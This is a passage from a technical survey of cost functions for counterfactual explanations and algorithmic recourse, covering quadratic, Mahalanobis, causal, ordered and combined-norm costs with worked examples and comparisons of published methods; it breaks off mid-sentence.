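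For other values of μ, each outer pixel rises by μ/(1 + μ). With μ = 9, the rise is 0.9, so the shift is nearly uniform. In a long row of pixels with μ = 1, the change shrinks to about 0.38 times its previous size at each step away from the pixel the model uses, but never reaches zero. The neighbour cost therefore gives local changes but not sparse ones, and in this example it alters pixels that the model ignores.

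### Changes that cost nothing

If Q is positive semidefinite but not positive definite, some nonzero change v satisfies Qv = 0. Any multiple of v has zero cost, and adding it to another change leaves that change's cost the same. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada give the example Q1 = 0, where 1 is the vector of ones, so making every pixel brighter by the same amount has zero cost. The matrix L has this property because a uniform shift creates no differences between neighbours.

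The effect of the free direction on the answer depends on the model. Suppose the three-pixel cost is L alone and the model's decision still changes only if the middle pixel rises by 1. Then the best change is (1, 1, 1), at zero cost. If brightness reflects only the camera's exposure, this result is useful because it shows that exposure alone can change the decision, but it doesn't show which shapes the model responds to.

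Now suppose that the model responds only to contrast, and that 2δ₂ − δ₁ − δ₃ must equal 1. Every change of the form (t, t + 0.5, t) meets this condition at a cost of 0.5, so an optimiser could return t = 0 or t = 1,000. Only the limits on pixel values restrict t. Adding a small squared l2 cost, εI, makes (−1/6, 1/3, −1/6) the single best change for any positive ε.

A free direction is reasonable when it changes only how the input was recorded, as with exposure. Money amounts on a logarithmic scale are a possible example in personal data. Converting every amount to another currency adds the same number to each, but so does a real doubling of an applicant's income, savings and debts, and the cost function would treat that as free too. It is safer to express all amounts in one currency beforehand and give every real change a positive cost.

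### The test on handwritten digits

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested a quadratic cost, but only on images. They used an oblique tree and MNIST digits, which have 28 × 28 pixels. The cost matrix had 1 on the diagonal and −1/4 for each pair of neighbouring pixels (up, down, left and right). They also constrained the search to add ink only, or to erase ink only.

A pixel away from the edge has four neighbours, so its row of this matrix sums to zero, which means the matrix is not quite I + μL. The cost there is a quarter of the sum of squared differences. Darkening a single pixel by 1 costs 1. Darkening a k × k block by 1 costs k if the block does not touch the edge, so a block of 100 pixels costs 10, while 100 isolated pixels cost 100. The matrix is positive definite, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state, but a uniform brightness shift still has a very low cost because only pixels on the edge,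 which have fewer neighbours, contribute to it. Changing the whole image by 0.1 costs 0.28, against 7.84 under squared l2.

The resulting pictures show changes in local groups of pixels, whereas the changes under l1 and l2 were scattered in arbitrary places. The evidence is visual, with no score for how local the changes are. The altered digits also remained hard to tell from the originals and did not look like the target class, so grouping the changes did not make the digits realistic. The experiments on census and credit data used only l1 and squared l2, so they do not show whether pairwise costs improve advice to people.

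Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada knew of no earlier use of a general quadratic cost. However, in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues had already considered a quadratic penalty on differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels.

### Smoothness penalties in images and time series

Other methods also penalise differences between neighbours, though their papers don't call this a pairwise cost. An important difference between these methods is which quantity the penalty makes smooth.

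Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, penalise squared differences between neighbouring pixels of the new image x, not of the change δ. This breaks the requirement that an unchanged image have zero cost. Take a thin stroke with pixel values (0, 1, 0), and add the squared l2 cost of the change to the squared differences in the new image. Leaving the stroke alone costs 2, but blurring it to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) costs 0.5. Minimising this total therefore alters the image even if the model requires no change. This may help the digit look natural, but part of the difference between the two images then has nothing to do with the decision. In a survey of 30 people, Jung and colleagues' digits were the most recognisable of those from four methods. Their ablation removed a different term, however, so we can't tell from the survey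 how much the smoothness penalty contributed.

For time series, *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (Lang, Ilg and colleagues, 2022) presents SPARCE, which trains a neural network to propose changes. SPARCE penalises the sum of the Euclidean distances between the changes at consecutive time steps. The distances aren't squared, so this cost isn't quadratic, but a shift that is constant over time again adds nothing to it.

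Lang and colleagues compared runs with and without the smoothness penalty on three datasets. On smartphone motion data, the penalty lowered their smoothness score from 0.06 to 0.03 (lower is smoother), with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03 over repeated runs. Adding a sparsity penalty instead also gave 0.03. The smoothness penalty did not change the score on recordings of people catching a ball (0.01) or on synthetic data (0.02). On the synthetic data, results were better with both penalties switched off, because the inputs that mattered began and ended abruptly. The gain from the smoothness penalty was therefore small and uncertain, and such a penalty can be wrong for data in which abrupt changes are normal.

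A later processing step can also undo the smoothing. CELS, the method that *Info-CELS* (Li, Bahri and colleagues, 2024) revises, blends the source series with the most similar series of the target class. A mask with values from 0 to 1 sets the mixture at each time step, and CELS penalises squared differences between neighbouring mask values. It then rounds each value to 0 or 1, which brings back abrupt jumps. *Info-CELS* drops the rounding and produced smoother series, all of which reached the target class. A smooth mask still does not guarantee a smooth change, because the change also depends on the difference between the two series.

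Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, leaves smoothness out of the cost and measures it afterwards. His examples come from marketing, where firms cannot easily change prices or budgets suddenly. His score adds up the changes in slope of the new values, so a budget that rises by the same amount each month scores zero, the best possible score. In his simulations, a heavier weight on the squared size of the change gave smoother plans when only the final forecast counted, but less smooth ones when every period counted equally. Penalizing large changes is therefore not a reliable way to get a smooth plan.

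Some methods get coherent changes without a smoothness penalty. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020) argues for changing one unbroken stretch of the series. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie pass changes to an image through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove those that look like noise.

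Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, make an objection that applies to all of these penalties, which do not model how a change at one time affects later values. For example, if a person with diabetes eats fewer carbohydrates now, her blood glucose changes later. They propose to change the input at one time, model the effect on the rest of the series, and only then check whether the prediction changes. A smoothness penalty makes later values similar to earlier ones, but it does not model how the body responds to food.

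### Neighbours in a table of personal data

The order of columns in a table of personal data is arbitrary, so placing "income" next to "age" does not make them related. An analyst who wants to use a neighbour cost has to state what relation between features it represents.

Neighbours are easiest to define when features are ordered in time. The credit card data that Jung and colleagues use include six monthly repayment statuses, six bills and six payments, so consecutive months are natural neighbours. But the result of the three-pixel example is less attractive when the pixels are replaced by months. If the model looks only at the middle month and needs a payment £100 higher, the counterfactual under the neighbour cost with μ = 1 also raises the payment in each of the other two months by £50. This is good advice only if changing a regular payment for a single month is harder for the applicant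 than changing all three. If the months have already passed, a smoothness penalty isn't enough. She can't change their values, so a hard constraint has to keep them fixed.

Neighbours could also be features that influence each other. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) points out that pricing each feature's change as a separate action makes sense only if the features are independent, or if the person holds all the others fixed. *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022) separates direct actions from the indirect changes that follow from them, and uses the indirect ones to lower the cost of recourse. A quadratic cost can represent a simple version of this. Suppose each unit of education (feature 1) raises income (feature 2) by half a unit without further effort. The applicant then pays only for the education and for any income beyond what it brings:

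E = δ₁² + (δ₂ − 0.5δ₁)² = 1.25δ₁² − δ₁δ₂ + δ₂².

Here q₁₂ = −0.5. The matrix is symmetric even though the influence runs only from education to income. The larger diagonal entry for education reflects that direction. Raising education by 1 and income by 0.5 costs 1. Raising education by 1 while income stays fixed costs 1.25, as if the applicant had to make an effort to keep her income down. The formula therefore makes sense only if she can't simply let her income rise.

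Pairwise costs can also treat two categories as close to each other. Under one-hot coding, moving from category d to category e costs q_dd + q_ee − 2q_de. With 1 on the diagonal, setting the coefficient for "renting" and "with family" to 0.5 lowers the cost of moving between them from 2 to 1 and leaves the other switches at 2. A positive coefficient lowers the cost here because one category's entry falls as the other's rises.

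Pairwise costs can require too many coefficients to set by hand. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's census data have 12 attributes, which form 66 pairs, but one-hot coding turns them into 102 columns, which form 5,151 pairs. An analyst can restrict the pairwise costs to a few relations that she can justify, compute Q from the covariance of the data, or learn Q from people's answers to a survey. Such a survey has to include questions about making two changes together, because comparing the difficulty of single features is not enough to estimate a pairwise cost. *GLOBE-CE* (2023), which presents a method for explaining a model's decisions about whole groups, notes that the feature costs Rawal and Lakkaraju derive from single-feature comparisons ignore dependencies between costs.

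## Pairwise costs taken from correlations in the data

An analyst who cannot set thousands of pairwise costs by hand can compute them all from the data. The usual choice is Q = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The cost

E(δ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

is the square of the Mahalanobis distance between x̄ and x. It stays the same if the analyst records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, because the covariances change along with the units.

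Suppose the two features are income and savings, each scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, and that their correlation is 0.8. Then Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1], and the cost is

E = (δ₁² − 1.6δ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / 0.36.

| Change (income, savings) | Cost with correlation 0.8 | Cost with correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| (1, 1) | 1.11 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2.78 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 10 | 2 |

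Raising both features costs less than half as much as raising income alone, and moving them in opposite directions costs nine times as much as moving them together. A stronger correlation widens these gaps. At a correlation of 0.99, raising income alone costs 50 and moving the two features in opposite directions costs 200.

Σ must have an inverse, but one-hot coding prevents this because each variable's columns always add up to 1. The analyst can fix this by dropping one column per categorical variable or adding a small number to the diagonal of Σ.

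### Rarity and effort

If the features follow a normal distribution, a profile that differs from the average by δ has a density proportional to exp(−E/2). People whose income and savings are both one standard deviation above average are then about 85 times as common as people whose income is one standard deviation above average and whose savings are one below. The costs in the table make sense as a measure of how unusual the new profile would be.

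These costs are an odd measure of effort. An applicant who raises both her income and her savings by one unit does everything that raising her income alone requires, and more, yet her cost is 60% lower. This breaks Ustun and colleagues' rule about larger actions. The lower cost could reflect effort if savings rose automatically with income, but a correlation doesn't establish that.

Karimi and colleagues illustrate the difference between a realistic profile and an achievable one with a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is refused a US visa. Students from other countries with similar records get visas, so the counterfactual profile is realistic, but the student cannot change their birthplace. Conversely, someone may be able to make changes that lead to a very unusual profile.

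Even as a measure of rarity, the cost works only for an applicant who starts at the average. For an applicant with low income and high savings, at (−1, 1), the change (1, −1) has a cost of 10, although it would take her to the average, the most common profile. The change (1, 1) has a cost of only 1.11, although it would take her to (0, 2), a slightly rarer profile than her present one. The cost measures how unusual δ would be as the difference between two people drawn at random. A dataset that records each person once contains many such differences but no examples of a person changing over time.

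### The conflict with sparse explanations

With Q = Σ⁻¹, the formula for the lowest-cost change that raises a linear model's score by b points becomes

δ = bΣa / (aᵀΣa).

Entry d of Σa is the covariance between feature d and the model's score, and aᵀΣa is the variance of the score. The formula therefore gives the change in each feature that a linear regression on the score would predict for someone whose score is b points higher. In effect, the advice is to become more like the typical applicant with a sufficient score.

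Minimizing this cost changes every feature that is correlated with the score, including features the model does not use. If the model uses only income and requires it to rise by 1, the solution is (1, 0.8), and the explanation mentions savings although they played no part in the decision. In the toy problem, where 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ must equal 6, the solution is (1.22, 1.17) at a cost of 1.59. The sparse alternative (2, 0) costs 11.1, seven times as much. A squared l2 cost without pairwise terms would at least not change features the model does not use.

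### Methods that use the covariance

*DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) addresses rare results by adding a second term. Its cost is the squared Mahalanobis distance from x̄ plus λ times the local outlier factor of the new profile. This factor compares how densely the data surround a point with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours, so a value near 1 is normal and a higher value indicates an isolated point. The second term can therefore penalise a move to an unusual profile such as (0, 2), to which the first term gives a low cost.

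Their solver needs a linear objective, so they replace the squared distance with the l1 norm of Uδ, where UᵀU = Σ⁻¹, and compute the outlier factor from a single neighbour. Many matrices U satisfy this equation, and they give different l1 costs. If U is triangular, the cost depends on the order of the columns. In the toy problem, the answer is (1.30, 1.04) with income first and (1.09, 1.36) with savings first. The l1 norm also doesn't make the advice sparse, because it favours zeros in Uδ, not in δ.

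Kanamori and colleagues report that the method was effective compared with existing ones in experiments on real datasets. In the bachelor's thesis *Advancing cost function design in Distribution Aware Counterfactual Explanation*, de Vries (2023) reran the comparison on two credit datasets, allowing at most three features to change. The table gives the mean Mahalanobis distance between x̄ and the counterfactual.

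| Cost function | Home-equity credit, logistic regression | Home-equity credit, random forest | German credit, logistic regression | German credit, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 weighted by spread | 8.21 | 2.38 | 6.96 | 3.20 |
| Shift in percentiles | 6.85 | 2.29 | 2.75 | 1.45 |
| Based on correlation coefficients | 11.82 | 3.53 | 8.04 | 6.07 |
| DACE | 3.59 | 2.30 | 2.32 | 1.82 |

DACE had the lowest distance for logistic regression, but for random forests the percentile cost did as well or better without using correlations. DACE was also much slower. For logistic regression on the home-equity data, it took 40 seconds per person, while the others took less than a tenth of a second. The comparison gives DACE an advantage, because DACE minimises a stand-in for the distance that the table reports. It also doesn't measure whether applicants would find the advice easier to follow.

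de Vries also tried a closer approximation to the squared distance, made of many straight segments. On the home-equity data, this lowered the mean distance for logistic regression from 3.59 to 3.09, so the l1 replacement does lose something.

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (Navas-Palencia, 2021) adapts the idea to scorecards, simple models that many banks use to decide on loans. A scorecard divides each feature's values into intervals and assigns points to each interval. Navas-Palencia combines an l1 cost, weighted by the inverse of each feature's range, with a Mahalanobis term and a cap on the number of changed features. The cap keeps the explanation sparse regardless of the correlations.

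His Mahalanobis term measures distance from the average profile, not from x̄. It therefore measures how unusual the result is, but it can fall when an applicant gives up an advantage. For the applicant at (−1, 1), the squared distance from the average is 10, and it falls to 2.78 if she gives up one unit of savings. The l1 term penalizes this change, so the advice depends on how the analyst weights the two terms.

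Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, derive a compromise. They treat x̄ and its counterfactual as two correlated draws from the same normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Given x̄, the most likely counterfactual is then

m = αx̄ + (1 − α)μ,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the two should be. The resulting cost is (x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m), which measures distance from a point on the line between x̄ and the average. Unless x̄ is itself average, staying put has a positive cost and moving towards the average lowers it. Like the smoothness penalty of Jung and colleagues, this cost can therefore recommend changes that have nothing to do with the model's decision.

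They substituted this cost into four existing search methods and generated 3,000 counterfactuals per method on each of four datasets. In all 16 comparisons, a larger share of the counterfactual's five nearest neighbours had the wanted class, so the new profiles looked more like real successful cases. But the number of redundant changes, which could be reversed without losing the wanted decision, rose in 12 of the 16. The largest increase, from 1.8 to 6.9, was on the home-equity data with the method of Wachter and colleagues. Williams and colleagues explain that a few directions in these data contain most of the variation and the model hardly uses the main one, so the search had to move along directions in which people differ little. To do this while respecting the correlations, it had to adjust many features slightly.

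Williams and colleagues also asked people which of two explanations was more satisfying. On synthetic lung cancer data, participants preferred a method that makes small changes, ignoring correlations, over one that returns real records (p = 0.014). On census and German credit data, they had no significant preference. Participants gave written reasons, such as preferring "yellow fingers over anxiety any day", from which Williams and colleagues infer that the cost people attach to particular features can matter more than plausibility.

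### The causal objection

A correlation between income and savings is relevant to effort if one of them brings about the other. *Algorithmic Recourse* develops this into an objection to computing costs from δ at all. The argument has three premises:

1. A person acts on some features, and other features change as a result.
2. Effort goes into the actions, not into the changes that follow from them.
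3. A cost computed from δ counts the total change in each feature, whatever caused it.

It follows that the change with the lowest cost need not be the one that takes the least effort.

The paper's example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank's model approves a loan when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and she is $25,000 short. An ordinary counterfactual search recommends adding $5,000 to the balance. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her balance, and 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 is the $25,000 she needs. When changes are divided by each feature's range, raising her salary has about half the cost of raising her balance directly, even though the resulting profile is further from where she started.

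Advice that ignores causes can also fail. The same paper gives a hypothetical example of a farming team that moves a rice paddy to higher ground to follow a counterfactual with a higher altitude. The move lowers the temperature, so the predicted yield may not improve.

On the German credit data, the paper assumed a causal graph and fitted its equations by linear regression. For 50 rejected applicants, the average cost of actions taken directly from the nearest counterfactual was 39% higher than that of the best causal actions under logistic regression, and 65% higher under a decision tree. These differences represent savings in effort only if the assumed causal model and the action costs are right.

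Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute. Saving $3,000 of a raise means not spending it, which some people would find hard. The example treats saving as a habit that continues without further effort.

A Mahalanobis cost partly meets the objection, since it makes savings cheap when they accompany income. The cost from the first example can be written as

E = δ₁² + (δ₂ − 0.8δ₁)² / 0.36,

so the applicant pays for her income and for any savings beyond what income predicts. But it can equally be written as

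E = δ₂² + (δ₁ − 0.8δ₂)² / 0.36,

under which she pays for her savings and gets the matching income free. The two formulas are identical, because a covariance has no direction. A gift from her parents would raise her savings without raising her salary, yet the cost gives the same discount both ways. The correlation may also come from a third feature, such as age, in which case neither discount is justified. Karimi and colleagues note that observational data alone cannot identify the causal model, so the analyst needs further assumptions or outside knowledge.

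### Costs that depend on the order of actions

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, who also developed DACE, addressed the problem of direction a year later in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*. Their method returns a list of changes and the order in which to make them. It uses an interaction matrix M, whose entry M_ij is the change in feature j that follows from raising feature i by one unit. M need not be symmetric, so it can represent job skill raising income without income raising job skill.

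The ordering cost is the sum of what remains of each change, in absolute value and scaled for each feature, after subtracting the part that earlier changes in the order have already brought about. The total cost is this sum, multiplied by γ, plus an ordinary cost such as DACE.

In the synthetic loan data, raising job skill by 1 raises income by 6. Raising income by 6 directly requires the full change of 6. Raising job skill by 1 first leaves no further change to make in income, so changing both features can have a lower ordering cost than changing income alone. The ordinary cost includes the full rise in income in both cases, and changing job skill adds to it. Changing both features therefore has the lower total cost only if γ is large enough.

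The order matters when one change undoes part of another. In the same data, an extra working hour per day lowers health by 0.5. If the applicant must end up with one more hour and 3 more units of health, she has to gain 3.5 units when she works longer first, but only 3 when she improves her health first. Kanamori and colleagues consider the second order more reasonable, but its cost is lower only because they assume that later changes do not affect a feature she has already changed. In reality, the longer hours would still lower her health, and she would end up with only 2.5 more units. *Algorithmic Recourse* points out that holding a feature steady against its causes may itself take effort, which the ordering cost leaves out.

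Their experiments used four datasets and three kinds of model. To fill in M, they estimated causal effects with an algorithm that can infer direction because it assumes linear relations and noise that is not normally distributed. The baseline first minimised the ordinary cost and then chose an order one step at a time. The joint search had lower average total and ordering costs in all 24 comparisons, which is expected because it minimises the total directly. In a more informative case from the diabetes data, both methods recommended the same four changes, and reversing their order cut the ordering cost from 0.825 to 0.528. They left tests with users for future work.

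### Two derivations of a quadratic cost

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024) defend the quadratic form in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, and their appendix derives such a cost in two ways. They assume that each person has her own positive definite cost matrix, which they learn by asking her questions instead of computing it from a dataset.

One derivation treats recourse as a control problem. At each step, the person makes an effort u, which moves her features from x to x + u. She pays uᵀRu for the effort and (x − x_r)ᵀS(x − x_r) for not yet having reached the target x_r, and she minimises the sum over an unlimited number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the lowest possible total is δᵀAδ, where δ is the whole change and A satisfies

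S = A(R + A)⁻¹A.

With one feature and S = R = 1, this gives A² = A + 1, so A is about 1.62. The person covers 62% of the remaining distance at each step, and a change of one unit costs 1.62 in total.

The result depends on costs being quadratic at every step and on effort in one feature not affecting the others. A can contain pairwise costs, which are its off-diagonal entries, only if R or S does. The control problem gives a reason to use a quadratic cost, but not to fill its matrix with inverse covariances, and it does not model the effect of income on savings.

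The other derivation does include such effects. Nguyen and colleagues suppose that a person's changes satisfy

δ = Wδ + ε,

where W holds the causal effects of features on one another and ε is the part of each change that those effects do not explain. They make four assumptions:

- The effects are linear.
- The causal graph has no loops.
- ε is normally distributed around zero, with covariance matrix D.
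- Of two changes, the person prefers the likelier one.

The cost is δᵀ(I − W)ᵀD⁻¹(I − W)δ, because the likelihood of δ falls as this expression rises. It equals the Mahalanobis cost of the first example if one unit of income brings 0.8 units of savings and the unexplained parts of income and savings have variances 1 and 0.36. A change in savings that follows from a change in income adds nothing to the cost, as the causal objection requires.

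This does not yet justify taking Q from an ordinary dataset. W and D describe how one person's features would change, while Σ describes how people differ. Σ gives the same cost as W and D, up to a constant factor, if everyone's features obey the same linear equations and the unexplained part of a person's changes varies in the same proportions as the unexplained differences between people.

The fourth assumption is also doubtful, because it equates likely changes with easy ones. The division by 0.36 reflects how seldom savings depart from what income predicts, not how hard it is to save. An analyst who knows the causal effects can keep W and replace D⁻¹ with weights for effort. If a unit of extra savings takes as much effort as a unit of income, the cost has the same form as the earlier one for education and income:

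E = δ₁² + (δ₂ − 0.8δ₁)².

Raising savings alone by one unit then costs 1 instead of 2.78.

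## Combining several penalties in one cost

An l1 cost keeps advice short, while a squared l2 cost makes large changes to any one feature expensive. An analyst can get some of both by adding them:

E(δ) = Σ c_d|δ_d| + λΣδ_d².

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada list an unweighted version of this sum among their useful costs. Here λ weights the squared l2 term, not the penalty for missing the desired decision.

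### What the squared l2 term changes

Suppose again that the score must rise by b points, so that aᵀδ = b. Once feature d has changed by δ_d, one more unit of it costs c_d + 2λ|δ_d|, and one more point of score costs that amount divided by |a_d|. As under squared l2 alone, every feature that changes must supply the next point at the same price, ν. A feature whose very first point costs more than ν stays where it is. Together these conditions give

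δ_d = sign(a_d) · max(ν|a_d| − c_d, 0) / (2λ).

To find ν, raise it from zero until the changes add up to b points.

In the toy problem, a = (3, 2) and b = 6. Let c = (1, 1). If feature 1 does all the work, it rises by 2, and one more point from it would cost (1 + 4λ)/3. The first point from feature 2 costs 1/2. Feature 2 therefore stays unchanged until (1 + 4λ)/3 exceeds 1/2, which happens when λ passes 0.125. Above that value the best change is

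δ = (18/13 + 1/(13λ), 12/13 − 3/(26λ)).

| λ | Best change | l1 size | Squared l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.125 | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | (1.69, 0.46) | 2.15 | 3.08 |
| 0.5 | (1.54, 0.69) | 2.23 | 2.85 |
| 1 | (1.46, 0.81) | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Very large | (1.38, 0.92) | 2.31 | 2.77 |

With l1 alone, the solution jumps from (2, 0) to (0, 3) as c₁ passes 1.5. The added term also smooths this change. With λ = 0.5, δ₁ equals (24 − 4c₁)/13, so it falls gradually as c₁ rises and reaches zero only at c₁ = 6. At c₁ = 1.5, where l1 alone gives a tie, any positive λ gives the single solution (1.38, 0.92).

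A larger λ can make the advice less sparse, because it raises ν and the advice includes every feature with c_d/|a_d| below ν. But unlike a pure squared l2 cost, the mixture still leaves weak features unchanged, because even a small change to them adds at least c_d per unit to the cost.

The number of features that change also depends on how far the applicant is from approval. In the toy problem with a required rise of b points, feature 2 changes as well as feature 1 once λb exceeds 0.75. With λ = 0.125, someone 6 points short should change only feature 1, while someone 12 points short should change both, by (3.38, 0.92). This seems reasonable for advice, and neither l1 nor squared l2 can produce it alone.

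### The elastic net in prototype-guided search

Statisticians call this kind of sum an elastic net. Van Looveren and Klaise put the coefficient on the L1 term instead and use β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂². With equal feature weights, β is 1/λ, so a larger β gives sparser answers. In the toy example, the answer is (2, 0) whenever β is at least 8.

The FISTA optimiser uses the gradient of the smooth terms and handles the l1 term by setting any change smaller than β to zero. Among the steps that reach a different class, it keeps the one with the lowest elastic net cost.

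They then add a term that pulls the counterfactual towards a prototype, a typical example of another class, because a sparse change can be unconvincing. If a model values a house above £500,000 once it has more bedrooms, the sparsest change adds bedrooms and leaves the floor area alone, which gives a house unlike most others in that price range.

On the breast cancer data, the prototype term cut the mean search time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds. It also lowered a score of how closely the counterfactual resembles the new class from 2.07 to 0.94, where lower is closer. The score compares how well two neural networks, one trained on the new class and one on the original class, reconstruct the counterfactual. The elastic net without prototypes gave the sparsest changes. But these data record a mean, an error and a worst value for each attribute of a cell nucleus, and with the prototype term, the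 search changed more values of the same attribute together. If the worst radius grows, the mean radius should usually grow too, so the less sparse answer is arguably better.

All the objectives they tested contain the same elastic net, so the experiments don't show whether it works better than l1 or squared l2 alone. They do show that the coefficients can be hard to set. On handwritten digits without prototypes, most of the search time went to finding a workable weight for the prediction term. If that weight was too small, the l1 term cancelled every change, and if it was too large, the changes were no longer sparse.

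### Counting features and limiting the largest change

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, present a search method called MACE and a different mixture, which adds l0, l1 and l∞. They first divide each numerical change by the feature's range and count any switch of category as 1, so no single change exceeds 1. Schleich and Zhang (2021), in *GeCo*, adopt the same cost for a faster system and write it as

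E(δ) = w₀‖δ‖₀/n + w₁‖δ‖₁/n + w∞‖δ‖∞,

where n is the number of features and the three nonnegative coefficients add up to 1. The l0 part limits how many features change, the l1 part limits the average change, and the l∞ part limits the largest one.

When l∞ is the only penalty, once one feature has changed by some amount, every other feature can change by up to the same amount at no extra cost. In the toy problem with equal ranges, l∞ gives (1.2, 1.2). The MACE experiments suggest that this property also affects real advice. For 500 people whom a random forest had placed in the lower income class of the census data, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 13.2% of cases under l0, 20.4% under l1 and 84.4% under l∞.

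Neither system used the full mixture of norms in its main tests. Karimi and colleagues ran MACE with one norm at a time, and Schleich and Zhang report that the MACE software fixes the coefficients so that only the l1 norm is used. Schleich and Zhang also used l1 alone in their main comparison, because some of the competing systems could not combine norms.

The appendix of the GeCo paper reports results for the coefficients (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) for l0, l1 and l∞. In both cases, GeCo always changed exactly one feature on the credit and census data, so roughly equal coefficients put sparsity first here. The first mixture guarantees this result whenever a single-feature answer exists. Changing one feature costs at most 0.5(1 + 1)/n, even if the feature moves across its whole range, while changing two features costs more than 0.5 × 2/n, however small the changes are.

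Schleich and Zhang found no significant effect from l∞ and suggest that l1 already limits the largest change. Another likely reason is that the total change and the largest change are equal when only one feature changes, so l∞ cannot alter the order of the single-feature answers.

The l0 term made less difference when the task required several changes. On artificial classifiers that needed one, two, three or four features to change, GeCo with l1 alone changed an average of 1.7, 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4 features. With half the weight on l0, it changed only as many as necessary. When five or more features had to change, both settings changed the same number.

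The search method can also affect sparsity. With the same l1 cost and a decision tree trained on the credit data, GeCo changed 1.27 features on average and MACE changed 3.39. In one census example, GeCo raised capital gains by 4,787, while MACE raised them by 4,826 and capital losses by 20. MACE stops once it is within a set tolerance of the lowest cost, which probably explains why its explanations can include small, unnecessary changes.

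### Which solver each mixture needs

The right solver depends on the shapes of the cost function and the model's target region. Linear conditions describe this region for a linear model or for one leaf of a decision tree.

| Cost | How to rewrite it | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| l1, l∞ or their sum | A variable t_d ≥ \|δ_d\| for each feature, and one variable t ≥ \|δ_d\| for all of them | Linear program |
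| l1 plus squared l2 | The same t_d, with the squares left in the objective | Quadratic program |
| Any mixture with l0 | A variable z_d, equal to 0 or 1, with \|δ_d\| ≤ M_d z_d | Mixed-integer linear program, or quadratic if squared l2 is included |

Feature d can change by at most M_d if z_d is 1, and can't change if z_d is 0. The sum of the z_d is then the number of changed features. The 0-or-1 variables are necessary because l0 jumps as soon as a feature changes, and no linear or convex quadratic formula reproduces that jump.

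One-hot categories and forests also require integer variables, whatever the cost function. Solving one small problem per leaf is practical for a single tree, but a forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has up to 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Parmentier and Vidal replace this enumeration with one binary variable for each level of each tree, or 500 variables here. They note that commercial solvers accept l0, l1 and squared l2 terms in the objective. Problems with integer variables are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly.

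MACE uses a logic solver. It translates the model and the cost into formulas, checks whether any counterfactual exists below a given cost, and halves the interval of possible costs after each check. About ten checks locate the minimum to within 0.001. The formulas stay linear with l0, l1 and l∞, but a squared l2 term would make them quadratic. GeCo uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and altering them. It only has to evaluate the cost, so it can handle any combination of penalties, but it doesn't guarantee finding the lowest-cost counterfactual.

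For neural networks, gradient methods such as FISTA can handle an elastic net penalty. They can't use l0 directly, because it only counts the changed features. That count stays the same when a changed feature moves slightly further, so its gradient there is zero.

### Adding quantities that have no common unit

The main objection to combined penalties is that their terms measure different things. The l0 term is the number of features changed, the l1 term is the total size of the changes, and the squared l2 term is the sum of their squares. The coefficients have to convert between these quantities, and the right conversion is rarely clear. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) calls such weights "largely arbitrary values" and drops the weighted sum for this reason. Navas-Palencia, who uses weighted sums, concedes that suitable weights are hard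 to choose, especially when the objectives have different scales.

In the toy problem, changing the units changes the advice. With λ = 0.1, the best change is (2, 0). If both features are recorded in units half as large, every value doubles. With the same coefficients, the l1 part of the cost then doubles but the squared l2 part quadruples, and the best change becomes (1.77, 0.35) in the old units. The applicant now has to change a second feature because of how the analyst recorded the data. A pure l1 or squared l2 cost would have given the same advice in both units.

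This is a strong objection to coefficients that analysts pick by habit, but it doesn't rule out sums. If every term measures effort, for instance in hours, the terms have a common unit. An l0 coefficient can stand for the effort of starting to change a feature, an l1 weight for the effort of each further unit, and the squared l2 term for how that effort grows. The l∞ term can stand for the time an applicant needs to finish, if she works on all her changes at once and each takes time in proportion to its size. The coefficients are then facts about the applicant, which an analyst can investigate and may get wrong.

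Navas-Palencia describes another option, called lexicographic optimisation. The analyst ranks the measures, minimises the most important one, and then minimises the next while limiting how much the first may worsen. In the toy problem, minimising the number of changed features and then the total change gives (2, 0). The analyst has to choose a ranking and a tolerance instead of an exchange rate, and has to solve one problem per measure.

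### Returning every Pareto-optimal answer

An analyst can also give the applicant several counterfactuals instead of choosing one. Dandl and colleagues took this approach early on. According to *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024), their method keeps four objectives separate and identifies the trade-offs from the set of Pareto-optimal counterfactuals. A counterfactual is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

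Trying many different weights doesn't always produce the same set. Suppose an applicant can win approval in three ways:

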